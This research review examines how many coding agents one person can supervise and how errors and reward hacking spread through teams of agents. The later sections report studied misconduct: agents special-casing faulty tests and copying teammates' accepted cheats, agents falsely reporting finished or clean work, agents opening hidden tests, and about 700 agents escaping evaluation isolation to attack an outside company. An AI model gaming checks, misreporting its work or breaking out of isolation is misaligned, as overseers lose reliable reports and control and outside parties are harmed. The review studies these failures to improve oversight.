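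*Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner, 2026) describes a project on a scale that more people could copy. Oliver Zehentleitner, an independent developer, divided an application among seven agents, with separate sessions for areas such as infrastructure, user accounts and coordination. He talked to them through a head agent. The build took 78 hours of elapsed time, and he worked on it himself for 20 to 24 of them. The big companies' accounts rarely include the hours a person worked. Sumner monitored his agents for most of 11 days and Carlini spent most of his effort on tests, but neither reports his hours.

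## How many agents one person can supervise

A person has the same amount of attention to divide no matter how many agents they start. Robotics researchers faced this problem two decades ago, when they wanted one operator to direct several machines, and their method for estimating how many one person can handle also works for coding agents.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away, and interaction time, which is how long the person must then attend to it.

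fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that works for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review takes up 5 of every 35 minutes of a person's time, so one person can run seven agents, with six working while the person reviews the other. An agent that works for 8 hours and then needs 20 minutes of review takes up 20 of every 500 minutes, so the estimate rises to 25 agents.

Longer unattended runs let one person supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than run time. The 8-hour agent works 16 times as long as the 30-minute one. If it also produced 16 times as much to review, each review would take 80 minutes and the estimate would fall back to seven agents.

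A high fan-out also doesn't mean high output. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood made one type of simulated robot five times as fast, and the average number that a person kept active fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The faster robots got stuck and needed help sooner. If a faster coding agent did the 30-minute job in 15 minutes, fan-out would drop from seven to four, but the person would still review 12 jobs an hour. Someone who runs fewer agents than a colleague may therefore get just as much done.

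### Why the real number is lower

Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people race for cash prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a path. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for robots that could plan a path rose to 9.1. Better robots and easier tasks both helped, as the formula predicts.

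But the researchers at first overestimated neglect time. They measured how long a robot could keep going by itself, although people in the experiment often stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. If the owner of the 8-hour agent checks on it after each hour of work and spends 20 minutes each time, fan-out is four instead of 25.

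Interaction time includes more than the review itself. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and telling it. They expected choosing and remembering to take longer as the number of robots grew. Suppose agents work for 30 minutes between reviews and each review takes five minutes. If remembering adds two minutes to each review, the estimated number of agents one person can supervise falls from seven to five. If it adds five minutes, the estimate falls to four.

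Queues lower the number further. The formula uses averages, so it assumes agents finish at even intervals. In practice, three may finish together and then none for 20 minutes. The table applies a standard queueing model to agents that work for an average of 30 minutes and need an average of 5 minutes of review, with both times varying at random.

| | Agents working | Agents waiting | Average wait | Reviews per hour |
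|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 agents, perfectly spaced | 6.0 | 0 | none | 12.0 |
| 7 agents, random times | 4.9 | 1.3 | 8 minutes | 9.8 |
| 10 agents, random times | 5.7 | 3.3 | 17 minutes | 11.5 |

With seven agents and random times, the person has nothing to review for almost a fifth of the day, but an agent waits longer on average for its review to start than the review takes. Adding three more agents keeps the person busier but doubles the average wait.

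A waiting agent costs much less than a waiting employee, so the main danger of a queue is that the person clears it by reviewing less carefully. The formula gives a higher limit when reviews are shorter, so by its count someone who approves everything after 15 seconds could run 121 of the 30-minute agents. Any claim about how many agents one person can supervise therefore needs to include how thoroughly that person checks the work.

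### ParallelPilot

In June 2026, Hosn and four co-authors interviewed 14 people at one research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three. Each person's maximum was generally between three and eight, although one had spread small, separate issues over 20 cloud sessions. Participants often started another agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. One person who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

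The interviews showed five practices for keeping parallel work under control.

- **Planning.** People cut the work into small tasks and wrote down the relevant files, constraints and criteria for success before starting any agents.
- **Isolating.** Eleven of the 14 divided the code so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.
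- **Logging.** People kept notes on each session because they forgot what they had asked for.
- **Observing.** Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance.
- **Triaging.** People had to decide which agent needed them first. They often missed questions and errors, and found an agent stuck when they came back to it.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that supports all five practices. It works out which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, proposes a plan, records each session, and shows a dashboard that flags agents that have finished, failed, stalled or asked a question.

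In August, 16 developers at the company tried ParallelPilot in a study. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks, or tickets, on a dating app and another 20 minutes for six on a shopping app. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only GitHub Copilot for the other, and the researchers varied the order. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
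|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| People who finished all six | 8 | 14 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Throughput rose by 63 per cent, and at their peak people ran about one more agent at once. The small increase in perceived control could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.414). People didn't trust the output significantly more or feel significantly more able to redirect an agent.

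The higher throughput can't all be attributed to the extra agent, because the tool also planned the work and warned people about tasks that would conflict, and the study didn't separate these effects. The results also don't suggest that three agents is a limit for experts, since 15 of the 16 participants rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

A more serious limitation is that nobody had to review or merge code. In Olsen and Wood's terms, ParallelPilot reduced the time spent choosing an agent and remembering its task, but the experiment left out much of the time people need to judge the work. A developer who has to read every change before accepting it would probably gain much less than 63 per cent.

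### How many agents people run

Most developers in 2026 ran one agent at a time. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people in late April, found that 69 per cent used a single agent in their current work, 17 per cent used several specialised agents, and 16 per cent used several overlapping or coordinated ones. It also found that 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

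Usage records from OpenAI's Codex are consistent with this. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) counted how many agents each user ran at once during one week in June. About two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one, and most of the others peaked at two. At OpenAI itself, only 10.7 per cent never ran more than one, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at some point. Many people can therefore run five agents at once, at least briefly. But OpenAI's staff make the tool and probably don't pay for their own tokens, and a weekly peak doesn't show how many agents they run in a normal hour.

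Two other sources don't count agents per person, though they seem to show much more parallel work. For *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026), Temporal, which sells software for coordinating agents, asked respondents how many agents their team was running. The median answer was five and the mean was 10.7, with one answer of 256, but Temporal presents these as figures for individual respondents. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4 per cent of the changes that agents proposed were open at the same time as another agent's proposal. A proposal stays open until someone accepts or rejects it, so much of this overlap may be finished work waiting for a person.

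One reason for the low numbers is that most agents don't work alone for long. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of June records from 3.2 million GitHub Copilot users. After a prompt, the median run lasted 63 seconds before the agent handed control back, and one run in ten lasted more than about six and a half minutes. If an agent needs a minute of attention after each run, fan-out is two for the median run and between seven and eight for a run of six and a half minutes.

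The pauses between Copilot runs typically lasted minutes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found far more idle time than working time in a separate set of 35,037 coding sessions. These pauses include lunch and meetings as well as review, so they don't measure interaction time alone, but they show that people already leave agents waiting.

First-person accounts from people who run several agents often put the comfortable limit at three to five. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (April 2026), Osmani put his own limit at around three or four. He found that running six half-supervised agents looked more productive, but he was more willing to merge the work of three agents when he had reviewed it properly. He also said he constantly worried that something was going wrong in a session he hadn't checked for 20 minutes. He quoted Simon Willison, who said that running four agents in parallel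 leaves him wiped out by 11 in the morning.

The difficulty of the work affects these limits too. Osmani says two agents on new architectural problems tire him faster than four on well-defined migrations. In a post that Groth quotes, a developer called Tibo reported running up to ten agents on most days and ending the day with his brain "fried". These accounts come from a few enthusiasts who chose to write about their experiences, but they fall within the range Hosn found in interviews.

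### What happens to the checking

Most people could supervise only one agent if they read every line it wrote. Hosn cites a blog post's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even the fastest reader would need three and a half times as long to read the slowest agent's code as the agent took to write it, which gives a fan-out of 1.3. The true figure is somewhat higher because agents also spend time running tests and reading files. Anyone who runs five agents on substantial programming work is almost certainly relying on tests, summaries or spot checks to review some of the code.

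*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produced, and 58 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Yet 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, and half of the respondents reported both a lighter workload and high demands from at least five of the ten supervision activities listed.

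Even among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a powerful command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for everyone else was 67 per cent, and the difference could be chance. People who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without a close look. This is a problem for the fan-out formula, because the long unattended runs that raise the number of agents may go together with weaker checks.

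In the same survey, 41 per cent of respondents said they often had an agent claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken, and 65 per cent had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. These are the impressions of people recruited through social media and a paid survey site. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also didn't compare people who ran one agent with people who ran several, so the survey can't establish that parallel work causes the problems.

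Temporal compared the number of agents a team ran with how often it had problems and found no correlation. This is weak evidence that more agents are harmless, because each team decided what counted as a problem, and a team that checks less will notice fewer. In an experiment that Hosn cites, 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had added. Fifty-six per cent accepted the malicious code even when a monitor had warned them.

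A better study would give the same developers one, three and six agents on similar work and have an independent reviewer count the defects that got through. It should also record how long each review took and how much code somebody later had to rewrite.

### Supervising through a coordinator

Many people who run large groups of agents would say that nobody needs to supervise each one. If a coordinator agent runs the workers, the person deals only with the coordinator, however many workers there are.

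By October 2026, Groth had a coordinator above his project coordinators. It passed new work to the right one, followed up on stalled work and sent him one digest each morning. He had tried the method for about a month with an earlier model, but often had to step into individual sessions. He says the same set-up worked once he moved to Claude Opus 5.5. His experience suggests that a coordinator helps one person supervise more agents only if it can work without frequent intervention.

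The coordinators did let Groth handle more work than the usual limit allows. One of his apps merged 662 sets of changes in five days, or about 132 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken him 11 hours a day, and he had other products to look after. A fresh agent reviews each change before the merge, so Groth has handed over most of the detailed checking as well as the coordination.

Suppose agents work for 30 minutes at a time, and a full review of each piece of work takes five. The person reads a one-minute summary of every piece and fully reviews one in ten, chosen at random. Compared with reviewing everything in full, this cuts the average time per piece to 1.5 minutes and raises fan-out from seven to 21. But if five pieces in every 100 contain a serious fault that the summary omits, the person will miss nine-tenths of those faults on average. There is also a 58 per cent chance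 that the ten pieces they review of the 100 are all fine, which would give them false confidence in the summaries.

With a coordinator, the person reads a summary of the work instead of the work itself. They can trust the summary, or check it and lose some of the time it saved. Reviewing the riskiest pieces would work better than reviewing pieces at random, but only if the person or the coordinator can tell which those are. People can trust a summary more when a strong test suite also checks the result, as in several of the largest builds.

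Relying on summaries may also make people worse at checking. Some of Hosn's participants felt less familiar with the code when ParallelPilot kept track of progress for them. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward", asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting less closely. Another reported "not thinking as hard". These comments come from a 20-minute exercise in which people remained in charge of each agent. A coordinator that also makes the decisions would presumably leave people even less familiar with the code.

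In Zehentleitner's build, which used a coordinator, his seven agents were active for a total of 138.5 hours, while he spent 20 to 24 hours of his own time. Each hour of his attention therefore supported roughly six or seven hours of agent work, which is close to the fan-out of seven in the 30-minute example.

On average, fewer than two agents were working at any moment during the project's 78 hours. A system can have many more agents than are working at one time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that Codex often started helpers early but in many runs never had several working at once.

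Zehentleitner didn't have time to review everything either. The project merged more than 650 sets of changes, and even if he had spent all his hours reviewing them, he would have had about two minutes for each. The coordinator reviewed them instead, but Zehentleitner tried out the finished application himself. He found three problems that the tests had missed: a chart that used sources he had deselected, an audio file whose stated length covered only its first segment, and report paragraphs that had not been verified.

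He also didn't let the coordinator decide whether agents could read or change real users' data. Each agent needed his approval in its own session, and a message from another agent saying that he had approved didn't count. When the coordinator once asked an agent to do such work without his approval, the agent refused.

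## How errors and cheating spread in groups of agents

When one person runs many agents, the agents read far more of each other's work than the person does. This saves them from repeating work but also exposes them to each other's mistakes and rule-breaking shortcuts. Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, so an agent reviewing a teammate's work may miss the same faults its teammate missed. Adding agents can therefore change how they behave as well as how much they produce.

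### Honest mistakes

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in groups of agents built with six popular frameworks. The claim eventually reached every agent in five of the six, although some of the groups included reviewers.

Their model of the spread resembles a model of an epidemic. Let *β* be the chance that an agent relying on the claim passes it on, in one round, to an agent that reads its work. Let *δ* be the chance that an agent drops the claim in that round. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

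*βρ* > *δ*,

where *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. If *n* agents all read each other's work, *ρ* is *n* − 1. If everything passes through a coordinator, it is the square root of *n* − 1. For 16 agents, that gives 15 and about 3.9, so an error should take off faster in a large flat team.

Xie and colleagues estimated *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025 for flat teams, values at which an error can spread between just two agents. In this model, a larger team mainly makes errors spread faster. A coordinator gave less protection than the formula suggests. With one in place, *β* rose to 0.67 and the claim reached every agent, whereas Kim and colleagues had estimated that coordinators reduce error amplification.

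Adding more copies of the same model does little to correct such errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which small models made rough numerical estimates. On three of four data sets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two runs of the same model and about 0.6 between two different models. Combining 30 agents' answers typically reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

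Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but the benefit is limited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that in tests with the card game Hanabi, most joint failures arose because some situations were hard for every model. Mixing models can't remove that difficulty.

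### Copying a teammate's cheat

Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents learn it from each other, using about 20,000 agents from six commercial models. Vaid fixed the predictions and analysis for each experiment in advance.

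Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to satisfy particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

When they worked alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file containing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, even if it was a cheat. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

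Those two figures could partly reflect coincidence, because teammates are copies of one model and a problem that leads one of them to cheat will probably lead others to cheat too. Vaid therefore compared new agents working on the same problems, using prepared files that differed in only one respect. Adding one accepted cheat had the following effect.

| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat |
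|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

This is good evidence that seeing the cheat caused the increase. But the starting rate of 44 per cent was already high for Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and no such sentence. A manager's description of how the checks work can therefore start the cheating before any agent has seen a teammate do it.

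### Why rejecting the cheat isn't enough

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheats in the file cheated anyway.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. But even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass the test. When single agents saw a working cheat with no label or author, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file might therefore work better than labelling them, though Vaid has not tested this.

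Warnings worked well if they came early. When the file had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning. A note in the file had almost no effect. Warnings also helped in *Mind Viruses* (2026), where goals that spread through agents' ordinary messages and files did not spread to agents with an explicit warning about them.

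Cheating could carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent cheated on the next, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so starting each job with a new agent removes most of the effect.

### Spread through a network of 256

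In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

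Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the results from the prepared files, because Vaid controlled only the planted agents, not which other agents had a cheating neighbour. Seeing honest teammates fail can also prompt cheating. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, compared with none of those given an empty file. Cheating does not always spread from a planted agent. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again contained a planted cheater.

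### Two agents are enough

Small teams are also at risk. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on coding tasks until the models learned to trick the testing software. They then gave another agent code from one of these models as examples for its own work. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 per cent of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85 per cent after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 per cent.

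Vaid found almost the reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat. The two studies used different versions of the models and different cheats, so a manager can't infer from either that one company's models are safe. About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents ran on Luna, which copied more readily than most models.

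On hard tasks, some models kept passing the cheat along a chain of agents after the original source was gone. Hu and colleagues found that reviewing the code reduced the number of cheats in the delivered work, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Copying can happen with only two agents, but a larger team is more likely to contain an agent that cheats without copying. If each agent independently has a 7 per cent chance of cheating by itself, the chance that at least one does so is 25 per cent in a team of four and 69 per cent in a team of 16. If 16 agents never see each other's work, about one will cheat on average and no others will copy it, but if they share accepted work, most of the others might.

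### How size changes what a group agrees on

Group size can also change a group's decisions when no agent cheats. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents pick one of two words, such as "short" and "tall". Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five turns. Nobody asks the group to agree, but nearly all groups end up using one word.

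Flint and colleagues tested four models in groups of two to about 10,000. For the larger groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate the game. Single GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between the words in one pair, but groups of three settled on the same word 60 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72 per cent, groups of 100 98 per cent and groups of 1,000 every time. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word in another pair, but groups of six or more leaned towards the other word.

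In a small group, whichever word gets ahead early by chance soon fills every agent's memory. In a large group, early luck mostly averages out, so the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. Those responses may favour one word even if a new agent has no preference. A slightly biased coin behaves similarly. If it lands heads 52 per cent of the time, the chance of a majority of heads is 53 per cent in three tosses but about 90 per cent in 1,001.

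A trial with three agents may therefore be a poor guide to what 300 will settle on. Flint and colleagues call the gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", but they say the term doesn't mean a conflict with human values. The game also has no right answer, whereas agents choosing a date format for a program can test whether the format works.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 in which every agent could see all the others' opinions. They found that the chance of an agent choosing the first of two opinions closely follows

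½[1 + tanh(*c*(*m* + *h*))],

where *c* is the pull of the majority, *h* is the agent's own bias and *m* runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. Take illustrative values of *c* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, it does so only 6 per cent of the time. The group can then stay with an opinion that its members would not have reached from an even split. With one Gemma model, more than 60 per cent of about 100 opinion pairs could trap a group this way.

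### An attack by about 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

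The evaluation had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The investigation also shows how hard such a group is to oversee. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, as well as the messages, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

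The incident doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced each other, because there was no comparable group of agents that couldn't communicate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 700 out of 1,200 therefore came from a minority unusually willing to cheat. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of influence, but the incident is evidence that agents can organise large-scale misconduct outside a planned experiment.

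Isolation is also harder to maintain with more agents, because only one of them has to find a gap and tell the others.

### Small and large groups on the same work

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing misconduct in small and large groups doing the same work. They placed one model with 1, 4, 8 or 16 scripted teammates. In one task, a teammate asks the model to approve switching off a required test, and the others support the request. In another, each teammate submits code and a test log, and one has deleted log entries to hide a forbidden change. The model gives a "false all-clear" if it leaves some logs unopened and misses the deletion, but still makes a claim about every log.

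| Teammates | Unsafe approvals, Claude Opus 5.5 | False all-clears, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 43% | 0% |
| 8 | 48% | 21% |
| 16 | 43% | 74% |

Larger teams alone did not cause either increase. When the 15 extra teammates were neutral, Opus approved the unsafe change in only 8 per cent of runs. In the second task, larger teams also had more logs to check, so Wu, Pappu and colleagues varied team size and workload separately. The models gave false all-clears in 27 of 56 runs with four teammates and 16 sets of code, but in none of 16 runs with 16 teammates and four sets. Whenever a model opened the altered log, it reported the deletion. Giving several reviewers a few logs each might therefore prevent most of these failures. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log and never approved the unsafe change.

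Vaid's results also suggest that a large team doesn't cause cheating by itself. When the file was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 did.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with organisations of agents running the same model on 12 business and software tasks. The organisations served the business goal better but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely. Manager agents often left ethical constraints out of the instructions when they split up a task, and reviewers tended to approve what they received. Across 90 consultancy organisations with 3 to 16 agents, the gap didn't depend strongly on structure. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and medical tasks but remained in a news recommendation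 task.

None of these studies compares the number of violations in live teams of different sizes, such as four and 100 agents, working on the same project. Such a test would have to hold constant the work per reviewer and the information each agent sees. Otherwise it would again mix the effect of size with the effects that Wu, Pappu and colleagues separated.

### What agents should share

Cutting off all communication would stop agents from copying each other's cheats, but also from sharing useful discoveries, such as the dead ends that agents noted in the Microsoft experiment.

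A manager can instead control what enters the shared record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. The tests have to be inaccessible to the agents, since agents in Destefanis and Aste's coding teams opened hidden tests without being told to look for them. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest repeating important restrictions in every worker's instructions, because a worker that sees only its own part of the job may never learn of them.
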